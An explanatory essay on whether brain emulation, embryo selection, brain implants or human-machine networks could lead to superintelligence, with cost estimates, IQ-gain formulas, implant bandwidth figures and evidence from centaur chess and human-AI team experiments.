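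Training can sometimes recover the missing numbers when they differ from one type of neuron to another. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from a small region and repeated it across the visual field, then used machine learning to adjust the missing numbers for each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. Many of the model neurons developed properties already found in real flies, such as responding to movement in a particular direction. This worked partly because the researchers had a good idea of what that part of the brain does. It would be harder to choose a training task for most of a human brain.

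In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues produced a virtual fly with 67 body segments that walks and flies realistically. Its body is based on microscope images of a real fly, but its movements are controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network trained partly by imitating recorded flies. Despite its realism, by the definitions above it simulates behaviour rather than emulating a brain.

Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammalian brains. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. This piece contains around 120,000 neurons, fewer than a fly's brain, but it has 25 times the volume and ten times as many synapses. Software found the 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons, so modellers of mouse cortex have to infer much of the wiring with algorithms. Other teams have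 run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of processors, but these were hardware tests that used much simplified neurons and could not reproduce a human brain's wiring, which nobody has fully mapped.

Brain activity is even harder to record than structure. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, and physical limits may prevent it in mammals. They propose measuring both structure and activity in worms, fish and flies, learning to predict activity from structure, and applying the result to bigger brains. Human emulation may depend on whether this works, because cheaper scanning won't help if nobody can tell how a neuron behaves from its scan.

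### From a fly to a person

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. The table applies the $100 figure to bigger brains.

| Brain | Neurons | Increase over the row above | Images at 10 nm resolution (terabytes) | Cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
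| Fruit fly | 140,000 | — | 80 | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500-fold | 1 million | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | about 1,230-fold | 2–2.8 billion | $8.6 trillion |

This rate probably underestimates the costs for mammals, because their neurons are larger than a fly's and have more complicated shapes. A mouse brain produces about 25 times as much image data per neuron as a fly brain.

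Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a similar, independent estimate for the mouse from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity. The report estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading $7–21 billion, which is $100–300 per neuron in total. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years.

Proofreading is the largest cost in that budget, and AI has helped most there. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest tracing software makes at most a tenth as many of the most important errors, which brings proofreading costs close to imaging costs for volumes of about a cubic millimetre. If the same held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to roughly half a billion dollars.

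Scanning a human brain would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much image data as scanning a mouse brain, so at the Wellcome Trust's prices the imaging alone would cost at least $400 billion and occupy 40,000 microscopes for five years. Even with better proofreading, imaging would have to become hundreds of times cheaper, perhaps through expansion microscopy, before a human scan cost no more than a large scientific project does today.

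Running the model is less of an obstacle for now. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would take about 10^14 operations a second and 1–2 terabytes of memory. A single leading chip is fast enough but would need several times more memory. They think the shortage of data is the more fundamental problem. The small size of the field is another obstacle, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation.

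According to a summary of the report that jonnonz1 reposted online, faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons is increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". The forecast for small brains seems possible for the fly, given Shiu's results, though the worm is a reason for caution. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate straight away.

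### How emulations could cause runaway change

It takes more than 20 years to raise and train an engineer, but copying an emulation of a good one would take only as long as copying a computer file. The number of engineers would then depend on the supply of computing power. If the copies worked on better chips or more efficient emulation software, their work would allow more copies to run. This is the same feedback loop as in AI research, with emulated humans in place of AI researchers, and it too would accelerate only if *r* is above 1.

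The loop might begin with a large jump in efficiency. The first successful team wouldn't know which biological details mattered, so it would probably include too many. Two of the workshop participants suspected that early emulations might have to track the states of proteins, while mature ones might need only spikes, voltages and ion channels. By the roadmap's figures, that change would reduce the computation required from 10^27 operations a second to 10^22 or less. A computer that could barely run one emulated person could then run 100,000.

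The owners could also use spare computing power to run one emulation faster. At 1,000 times normal speed, a year of thought would take just under nine hours. The distance between the computer's parts would limit the speed. Signals take at least a millisecond to cross a human brain, and light travels 300 km in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the parts of a computer emulating a brain in real time can be up to 300 km apart. At 1,000 times that speed, they would have to fit within 300 metres. Speed would help emulated mathematicians and programmers more than chemists, because a laboratory test that took a day would seem to last almost three years.

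To make any single mind cleverer, someone would have to edit the emulation, for example by adding neurons or adjusting how readily its synapses change. Experimenters could save the original, make a thousand copies, alter each one differently, keep the best and repeat the process. This could take days, whereas doing the same with children would take a generation.

Editing an emulated brain would be difficult. Emulation is attractive because it could copy a brain without anyone understanding how it works, but without that understanding, no one would know what to change. Most random changes to a working brain would presumably damage it, and if emulations are conscious, each failed edit would hurt someone. Governments might well forbid such editing. Even without it, a few million fast copies of capable people could bring about a singularity in the accelerating-change sense, and they might also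 discover how to build another kind of superintelligence.

How suddenly human brain emulations arrived would depend on which technology matured last. If it were computing power, Sandberg and Bostrom expect that emulations of increasingly complex animals would appear over many years, giving people time to prepare. If it were the ability to interpret scans, progress from simple animals to humans could be quick, because the scanners and computers would already exist. The present shortage of data makes a sudden arrival somewhat more likely than it seemed in 2008, although the cost of imaging a human brain would slow progress.

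### Would brain-inspired AI come first?

Bostrom considers emulation feasible in principle. He wrote in The Conversation that it needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. But he argues that before anyone could copy a person accurately, they would be able to make a cruder copy with a distorted, roughly human mind, and that before they could do even that, their research would probably have led to neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI.

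This is plausible because an AI developer needs to know much less about the brain than someone trying to emulate one. Copying a person requires the right parameter values for billions of neurons, while building an AI might only require discovering the rule by which a small patch of cortex learns and applying it in a network of any size. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned this possibility in the roadmap. The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, has argued that emulations would arrive before other human-level AI.

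The objection does assume that mapping brains will reveal principles useful for AI. If researchers can copy a brain without understanding it, they could have a complete connectome and still learn nothing that helps AI developers. In the fly work, much of the help has gone from AI to brain mapping, since software traced the neurons and machine learning supplied numbers that the scan couldn't.

The fall in proofreading costs supports the argument that AI is bringing emulation closer, but it doesn't show that emulation would come first. Mapping a human brain with today's tools would still cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and an AI that could make emulation possible by inventing new microscopes and working out how neurons behave could probably improve AI too. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that powerful AI could greatly speed up work on emulation, but noted that human-level AI would remove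 some of the scientific and economic reasons for doing it.

There might still be one reason to develop brain emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that they could supply a large amount of trusted human thinking while people are developing superintelligence. They would have to arrive in time, and their best chance would be if AI stalled at a level where it could trace neurons and help design microscopes but couldn't take over AI research.

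## Could genetics or brain implants make humans superintelligent?

A brain emulation would begin with a mind of ordinary ability, which someone would then have to find a way to improve. Human enhancement tries to improve human brains directly. Genetic methods aim to produce children with more able brains, while implants would connect electronics to adults' brains. At present, genetic selection can offer perhaps a few IQ points, and implants have mainly restored ordinary abilities to paralysed people.

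### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one of the embryos to the womb. A clinic can first take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so the clinic can calculate a polygenic score, a prediction that adds these effects up:

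$$S = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and $\beta_j$ is the variant's effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of very many people. Embryo selection for intelligence means transferring the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

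$$\text{gain} = E_n \times \sigma_s$$

$E_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The other factor, $\sigma_s$, is how much one couple's embryos differ in the part of IQ that the score predicts. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, and about half of the genetic variance in a population occurs among children of the same parents. If the score accounts for a share $R^2$ of the variance in IQ, then

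$$\sigma_s = 15\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed nearly perfect prediction and used a spread of 7.5 points among siblings. The formula gives this spread if genes account for half of the variance in IQ and the score captures all of it. The best of ten embryos would then have an expected advantage of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. The table applies the same formula to weaker scores.

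| Variance in IQ that the score explains | Spread among siblings (IQ points) | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 33% | 6.1 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Selecting from a hundred instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60%, and few couples have even ten usable embryos. Better prediction helps more, since a genetic score that explains 50% of the variance gives over three times the gain of one that explains 5%.

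### What today's scores can predict

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016–17, estimates that the common variants in standard genetic tests could explain at least 33% of the variance in IQ scores. This would limit the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about nine IQ points. Existing genetic scores explain much less of the variance because nobody has accurately measured all the variants' tiny effects. In 2018, a large genetic study by Lee and colleagues produced a score that explained 7–10% of the variance in cognitive performance. At 10%, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about five points.

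Even five points is probably too high. Parents who carry variants associated with high test results may also give their children more books and better schools, so part of what a genetic score predicts comes from the home. That part helps predict differences between families, but not between one couple's embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. If, for example, the score's effect were 40% smaller among siblings than among strangers, the five points would fall to three. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that screening embryos with the technology of the time would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average.

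A gain of this size would be hard to notice in any one child. Suppose siblings typically differ from their family's average by about 10 points for reasons the score doesn't capture. With an expected gain of three points, nearly four in ten of the chosen children would still fall below the average their parents could have expected without selection.

Companies already sell polygenic embryo screening. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) reports that parents can use polygenic scores to choose embryos that a company deems "intelligent", and expects use to grow despite substantial clinical uncertainty. The review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that fertility clinics don't offer the screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready. Another review, *Foretelling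 the Future*, describes it as experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes.

Screening is also too recent for any of the resulting children to be adults, but a company can test its score on pairs of adult siblings instead. It can calculate their scores from their DNA and see how often the sibling with the higher score did better on an IQ test. For the result to be convincing, independent researchers would have to repeat it with siblings whose data was not used to build the score. They would also need to test people of different ancestries, because scores predict best in populations like the one that supplied the data, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains.

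Independent researchers have examined disease risk more thoroughly than intelligence. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes a model in which parents choose one embryo from ten. In most cases, the reduction in disease risk was very small and highly uncertain. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) found in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* that parents reduce disease risk more by choosing the lowest-risk embryo than by only discarding the highest-risk ones. Parents selecting for IQ would normally use the better strategy and choose the top-scoring embryo, so the weak point is how well the score predicts IQ.

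Small average gains in IQ can still matter because they raise the share of people with very high scores. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. Among children with an average gain of 11.5 points, about one in 80 would, and with an average gain of three points, about one in 390. If one birth in fifty involved selection, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by about 17% with the larger gain and 2% with the smaller one. The extra scientists would be useful, but their abilities would be within the existing human range. Shulman and Bostrom also expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

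### Many generations in a laboratory

Selection could achieve much more if nobody had to wait for each generation to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine those into new embryos. They would repeat this several times before any child was born. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with describing the technique in its current form in 2009. A commenter on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* found an earlier version in a 1998 paper by Haley and Visscher.

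If each round took six months, five rounds would take two and a half years instead of more than a century. With the near-perfect prediction that Shulman and Bostrom assume, choosing one embryo in ten in each of the five rounds would add about 57 IQ points, or somewhat less as selection used up the genetic variation. The average child born this way would have an IQ that only about one person in 14,000 reaches today. With a present-day gain of three points per round, the total would be about 15 points.

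Going beyond the ablest humans would take more rounds, and the arithmetic becomes less reliable at that level. Researchers estimate each variant's effect from people in the ordinary range. They have no data on people who carry nearly all the favourable variants, and some of those variants might work badly together. IQ also describes a person's position relative to a population, so an IQ of 250 doesn't correspond to any measured ability.

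The missing step is to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have bred healthy mice this way, but not people. According to EA Forum, the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expects the first such human birth in the 2030s. But in the surveys EA Forum cites, only 13% to 28% of the public supported genetic testing of embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was similarly unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply.

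Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it doesn't depend on which variants the parents carry. *Embryo editing*, a companion analysis to the one on selection, gives the largest known effect of a single variant on intelligence as about half an IQ point. If half of all embryos have the less favourable version, editing that variant without first checking which version the embryo has would gain a quarter of a point on average. Gains from different edits add up, but even if every variant had an effect that large, gaining 15 points would take about 31 successful edits.

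Editing also requires better knowledge than selection, because an editor must know which variants affect the brain. A polygenic score can use as a marker a variant that has no effect itself, provided people usually inherit it with one that does, but editing only the marker would achieve nothing. Each edit also risks damaging the DNA elsewhere or changing only some of the embryo's cells, and these risks grow with the number of edits.

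The law is also an obstacle. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Since 2015, the US Congress has used spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to create a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Embryo selection faces looser rules in the United States, but Britain permits embryo testing only for serious medical conditions. Ishii wants policymakers to consider prohibiting polygenic selection, with a possible later exception for serious diseases that begin in adulthood.

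### The twenty-year wait

A child born from an embryo chosen in 2027 might start doing research around 2050. In those 23 years, an AI company that needs three months to train a leading model could complete about 90 training runs, one after another.

Iterated selection doesn't avoid this delay, because the last embryo still has to grow up. If scientists could make human eggs and sperm from stem cells by 2035, and then needed two and a half years for five rounds of selection, the resulting people would start their research careers around 2060. Even if they developed better methods and used them for their own children, they couldn't shorten childhood the way an AI company can shorten a training run, so the next generation would begin work around 2090.

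Drugs would avoid the wait, since they can act on an adult brain within an hour. But stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil mostly help people stay awake and concentrate. They help tired people most, do little for people who are rested and already thinking well, and can make thinking worse if the dose is too high. Evolution may be part of the reason. If a small change in the level of one brain chemical made people much more intelligent without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have produced it already. There may be exceptions, such as changes that would have used too much energy when food was scarce, but no known drug improves intelligence enough to matter for a singularity.

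### What implants have restored

Brain implants can work in adults, and engineers can improve them in years instead of generations. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses a robot to insert thin electrode threads into the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons while the participant tries to move a hand, and software learns to translate that activity into cursor movements. This restores a lost ability by bypassing damaged nerves. To raise intelligence, an implant would have to let healthy people solve problems they couldn't solve with a keyboard and a screen.

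Neuralink implanted its first participant in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports 21 participants by January 2026, with trials open in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports over 30 by November. That month, the FDA allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial of the implant, which is still experimental. A pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that this one is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement.

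Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10–15% of electrodes were working in the first participant's implant, and 39% in the second's. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink says that signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after changes, and that it has recorded no serious adverse effects from the device.

The software has also improved. Signals drift from day to day, so participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating the system. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) describes how Neuralink trained an AI model on over 50,000 hours of recordings to find stable patterns in the drifting signals. Some participants now need only about ten minutes of calibration a week. One participant controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, beating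 the company's previous record of 10.39. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so this figure measures how quickly and accurately someone can choose among targets. Neuralink says the record is higher than most able-bodied people's scores, but the company reported the result itself, and different laboratories use different tests.

Neuralink is testing an implant that decodes attempted speech for participants who can't speak. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that one participant produced 75 words a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8%, though this is a single early result. Engineers also connected a participant's implant to the AI agent Grok, so that he could mentally say "Hey, Neuralink", describe a task and let the agent carry it out on his computer.

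Neuralink's rivals are trying other ways to read the brain. Synchron places its electrodes inside a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. Paradromics claims in *Think Fast* that its implant achieved over 200 bits per second. The preclinical test measured how much information the device could pick up, not how quickly a patient could choose what to say.

Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, wants to avoid electrodes. It raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026). The company plans to link to neurons through molecules and to send and receive information by ultrasound, partly by detecting changes in the brain's blood flow. Blood flow takes a second or more to respond to neural activity, so this signal alone seems unlikely to give a faster connection than electrodes. The main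 advantage over electrodes would be safety, which matters a great deal if the customers are healthy. According to Inc. Russia, Altman predicted in 2017 that people and machines would merge between 2025 and 2075.

### How fast can a person communicate?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge thought that a brain implant carrying even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. Paralysed people have since found 10 bits per second useful, perhaps partly because people without disabilities don't use much more.

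Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. The table compares some of the paper's figures with rates for implants. The rates for words are converted from words per minute in the same way as the typist's, ignoring errors.

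| Activity or connection | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Decoding imagined handwriting, earlier implant | 1.5 |
| Neuralink, typing with imagined fingers at up to 40 words a minute | about 3 |
| Neuralink, attempted speech at 75 words a minute | about 6 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse, by Neuralink's figures | 8–10 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Neuralink, cursor record | 11.3 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
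| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Vinge's useful link for stroke victims | 100 |
| Vinge's link through the optic nerve | about 1 million |
| Capacity of the optic nerve, by Zheng and Meister's estimate | up to 100 million |

The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average of activities that range from about 5 to 50, and the measurements differ in how far they correct for the predictability of language. Angle's article *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, on the website of Neuralink's rival Paradromics, puts the limit for perception and behaviour at under 50. A speech implant might therefore still become several times faster, but nothing in the table suggests that people could use thousands of bits per second if they weren't limited by the speed of their fingers.

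Elon Musk believes brain implants could. Zheng and Meister quote him as saying that Neuralink is meant to solve a "bandwidth problem" and make people "symbiotic with AI". They reply that he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone. In their view, people feel that their inner life is much richer than their speech because they could have any of a great many thoughts in the next second, even though they have only one at a time.

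Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, thinks the question is less settled. Existing measurements come from people using their bodies, so they can't rule out that the brain forms plans faster than the body can carry them out. But Jiang gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from adding electrodes. An implant with more electrodes might detect a word someone is considering, another they have just rejected, and a third they are reading silently. The person still has to decide which to say. Better prediction can reduce the number of choices, but at some point the speed of choosing becomes the limit.

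Even if people could choose text and commands faster, most intellectual work would benefit only modestly. If a researcher spends a tenth of her day entering text and commands, an instantaneous interface would make her only about 11% more productive, because she spends the rest of her time reading, thinking and waiting for results.

### Is the bottleneck the brain or the connection?

Bostrom objects that sending more data into a brain does little good unless the brain can interpret it. This fits with Zheng and Meister's estimate that the optic nerve already has about ten million times the capacity that a person's behaviour requires.

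An implant also couldn't simply load a skill into the brain. Jiang gives the example of playing the piano, which depends on the size and strength of the player's hands and on years of correcting errors by ear, so one pianist's brain activity wouldn't fit another person's body. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to transfer, and says stimulation might help people learn skills faster.

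Kurzweil's vision of a merger offers a reply to Bostrom. He expects tiny devices in the brain to connect it to artificial neurons in the cloud. These would think as further layers of the brain and pass on their conclusions, so the brain wouldn't have to interpret a flood of data. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose instead of having surgery (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

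Zheng and Meister's limit is a much better argument against Musk than against Kurzweil, because it applies to what a whole person does, and the parts of one brain exchange far more information than that. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the human brain. If each carries about 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's figure for a typical neuron in the cortex, together they carry about 2 billion bits per second. A Neuralink implant has about 1,000 electrodes. If each recorded one neuron, they would pick up about 10,000 bits per second, 200,000 times less. Kurzweil's artificial layers might not need a connection that carries as much information as the one between the two halves of the brain, but they would presumably need one that carries far more than present implants do.

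More electrodes wouldn't be enough, because the brain and the new layers would have to learn to work together. In 1993, Vinge wrote that sticking a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it", and suggested having the grid in place while an embryo's brain was forming, so that the two could develop together. He proposed trying this in animals first. In people, it would again mean waiting twenty years for the child to grow up.

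A recent Neuralink patent takes a similar approach in a brain that has already formed. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that technicians would grow outside the body and lay on the surface of the brain. These neurons would grow into the tissue and make their own connections. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would stimulate them. Living cells might connect to far more neurons than metal threads can, while displacing less tissue. But the patent doesn't show that the device works or that an adult brain would learn to think with it.

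Even if the connection worked, most of the further gain would come from the artificial part, as Hutter expected. Kurzweil would still call the combination a person, but in his reply he effectively concedes most of Bostrom's claim, because someone would first have to build artificial neurons that can do useful thinking. The test with Grok is already a small-scale example, since the participant gives a short instruction and the AI does the work. A healthy user can do the same with a keyboard.

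### Would enhanced people start a loop of their own?

Genetic enhancement could speed up its own progress, since a generation with more gifted scientists would probably learn more about genes and brains. But each cycle takes 20 to 30 years, and the first selected children will add only a little to the research. If selection made a whole generation of geneticists 20% more productive, and their discoveries made the next generation 50% more productive, the gains would be growing, but the second would not arrive until about 2080.

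Brain implants have a shorter development cycle than genetic enhancement, but they haven't yet improved anyone's thinking in a way that would help develop the next generation of implants. Nearly three years passed between Neuralink's first implant and permission for its pivotal trial. That is slow compared with software, but fast enough for many cycles in a century. Self-improvement can't begin until an engineer with an implant designs better implants than the same engineer would with ordinary tools. The first convincing evidence would be an independent trial in which healthy implant users outperformed equally skilled people who used the same AI through a good screen.

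In IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*, Musk predicts that implants will one day augment "intelligence and senses and bandwidth". They would also have to spread widely to have much effect on research. The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients* quotes the head of a rival company, who interprets Neuralink's plans for high-volume production as hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands. Most of the first recipients will be patients, since healthy scientists have little reason to undergo brain surgery to control a cursor about as fast as they can with a mouse.

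The most talented enhanced researchers might well choose to work on AI, because a better AI system can be copied as soon as it is ready, while an enhanced embryo takes two decades to grow into one adult. Enhancement would then bring AI sooner without producing a separate intelligence explosion. Enhanced people who began their careers in 2050 could speed up AI in this way only if nobody had already automated AI research by then. For now, AI is helping enhancement more than enhancement is helping AI, since AI decodes the signals from implants and may make polygenic scores more accurate.

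The genetic route would matter most if AI stalled for several decades, because children born from selected embryos would reach adulthood even if AI companies ran out of ideas or money. A few hundred thousand unusually able scientists in the 2060s might then solve the problems that had stopped everyone else. Reaching that number depends on law and public opinion as much as on genetics, and parents would have to start choosing embryos long before anyone could know that AI had stalled.

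## Could networks of people and machines become superhuman together?

Human enhancement improves brains one at a time, but a network might make ordinary minds more capable by connecting them better, without surgery or a wait for a new generation. Vinge thought the Internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, was progressing fastest of all the projects he recommended in 1993.

### When does a group count as a mind?

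A group can outperform its members without being a superhuman mind. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of research on chess, give two measures of how well a person and a machine do together. Write $P(H)$ for the person's performance alone, $P(A)$ for the AI's and $P(H+A)$ for the team's. Then

$$\text{augmentation} = P(H+A) - P(H)$$

$$\text{synergy} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H), P(A)\}$$

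*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments that show the difference between outperforming people alone and outperforming both people and AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, an AI system 73%, and the two together 69%, so the team did better than people alone but worse than the AI. In identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%, so the team beat both.

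A pair that identifies birds better than anyone else still isn't a superhuman mind, because it does only one thing. By Bostrom's definition, even the scientific community doesn't qualify. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sets a less strict standard for networks of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task through many steps. It would count such a network as generally intelligent if the network routinely solved problems that no member could solve alone, in enough different fields. The paper also allows that a group can have beliefs and aims that differ from its members', as a company can.

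Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, use an even lower standard. They describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and conclude that the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. This seems too generous. The system could manage a city's grain, but it couldn't raise a child, tell a joke or learn another trade, as the scribe could. Most markets and bureaucracies are similarly narrow.

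Even if a network of researchers isn't a mind, it could still bring about a singularity in the accelerating-change sense if its work kept speeding up.

### The Internet and Digital Gaia

In Vinge's Internet scenario, as Gizmodo summarises it, humanity and its networks, computers and databases together become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In his 1993 essay, he suggested that software could help a team keep its attention on one subject, share its records, and use each member's expertise without ego getting in the way. He wanted designers to treat such a team as a "combination organism". By 2010, Vinge thought that people plus cloud computing had already changed intellectual life radically, but he noted that the human side can never exceed a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

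Digital Gaia would put networked sensors, processors and devices that act on the world into nearly everything, including our bodies. Vinge pointed to Karl Schroeder's novels. In one of them, people can ask the dust for an aircraft, and the dust motes evolve one on the spot.

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that distance limits what any network of people and machines can do as one agent. An agent can't respond as a whole faster than signals can cross it. Opposite sides of the Earth are 20,000 km apart along the surface, about 67 times the 300 km that Sandberg and Bostrom allow for a brain emulated in real time. A planet-sized mind with the same design would therefore be about 67 times slower than a person.

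The network could respond faster by letting each part act on local information, but then the parts may disagree. Takahashi cites two results from computer science. When a fault cuts a network in two, each half must either stop answering or risk contradicting the other. And if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may fail, no procedure can guarantee that the others will ever agree. He concludes that unless someone finds a way around these limits, Vinge's awakened network would be too slow to predict and control events well, and might be no more than a collection of interdependent agents.

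This is a good argument against a planet-wide network that must act as one agent in a fast contest, but it is much weaker against one that does research. Light could carry a question to the opposite side of the Earth and bring back an answer more than 200 million times a year. Takahashi himself accepts that a network can usually avoid the problems of agreement by waiting long enough. A network of machines alone could also avoid most of the delay by keeping its computers in one building.

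People in a network face a tighter limit. By Zheng and Meister's figures, two people in conversation share about 200 million times less information per second than the two halves of one brain do. A faster network wouldn't change that difference. People can divide a problem and report their results to each other, but they can't work on it as closely as the parts of one brain can.

Digital Gaia would avoid this limit because it consists of machines. But even if billions of sensors reported every temperature and heartbeat on Earth, some program would still have to work out what the readings meant and what to do about them. If that program were intelligent enough, Digital Gaia would be an AI with many sensors. Vinge doesn't explain how the intelligence would arise without such a program.

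### How chess teams lost their advantage

Vinge also proposed in 1993 that chess tournaments should admit teams of people and computers. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced a version of this called advanced chess, in which each player could consult a chess program. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that human-machine teams did better than either the best humans or the best machines alone in "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. The programs calculated tactics, and the people contributed strategic judgement and long-term plans. Kasparov thought that weaker players could compensate by managing several programs well.

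The advantage shrank as the programs improved. Suppose a program finds the best move in 95% of positions, and its human partner overrules it in 3%. If the partner corrects a mistake in a third of those cases and rejects the best move in the rest, the team finds the best move only 94% of the time. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue more generally that as the machine gets better, a person has fewer chances to improve its choice and more chances to make it worse. They cite tournament evidence that ordinary chess ability came to matter less in these teams, and skill at choosing and tuning programs more.

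Human help remained useful for longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which discusses a 2018 collection of games, describes people and programs researching openings together more than a decade after programs had surpassed the best humans. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes one of his own games, in which he found a winning rook move. The programs of the time preferred to castle, which led to a draw, because they couldn't look far enough ahead to find the win.

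Then programs based on neural networks arrived. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. By 2023, strong events regularly ended without a single win.

Despite those draws, the human partners may still have had something to contribute. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, so draws between nearly perfect teams don't reveal which is better. Research has no such limit on how much better a team can do. Shoresh also found a lot of potential for synergy in simulated teams that combined a strong chess program with one trained to imitate human players. But to achieve it, a team has to know which partner to trust in each position, which gets harder as the gap in ability between them grows.

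### Experiments with people and AI

A pattern similar to the one in chess appears in a much wider set of tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences below are in standard deviations, with a plus sign where the team did better.

| Comparison | Average difference |
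|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 |

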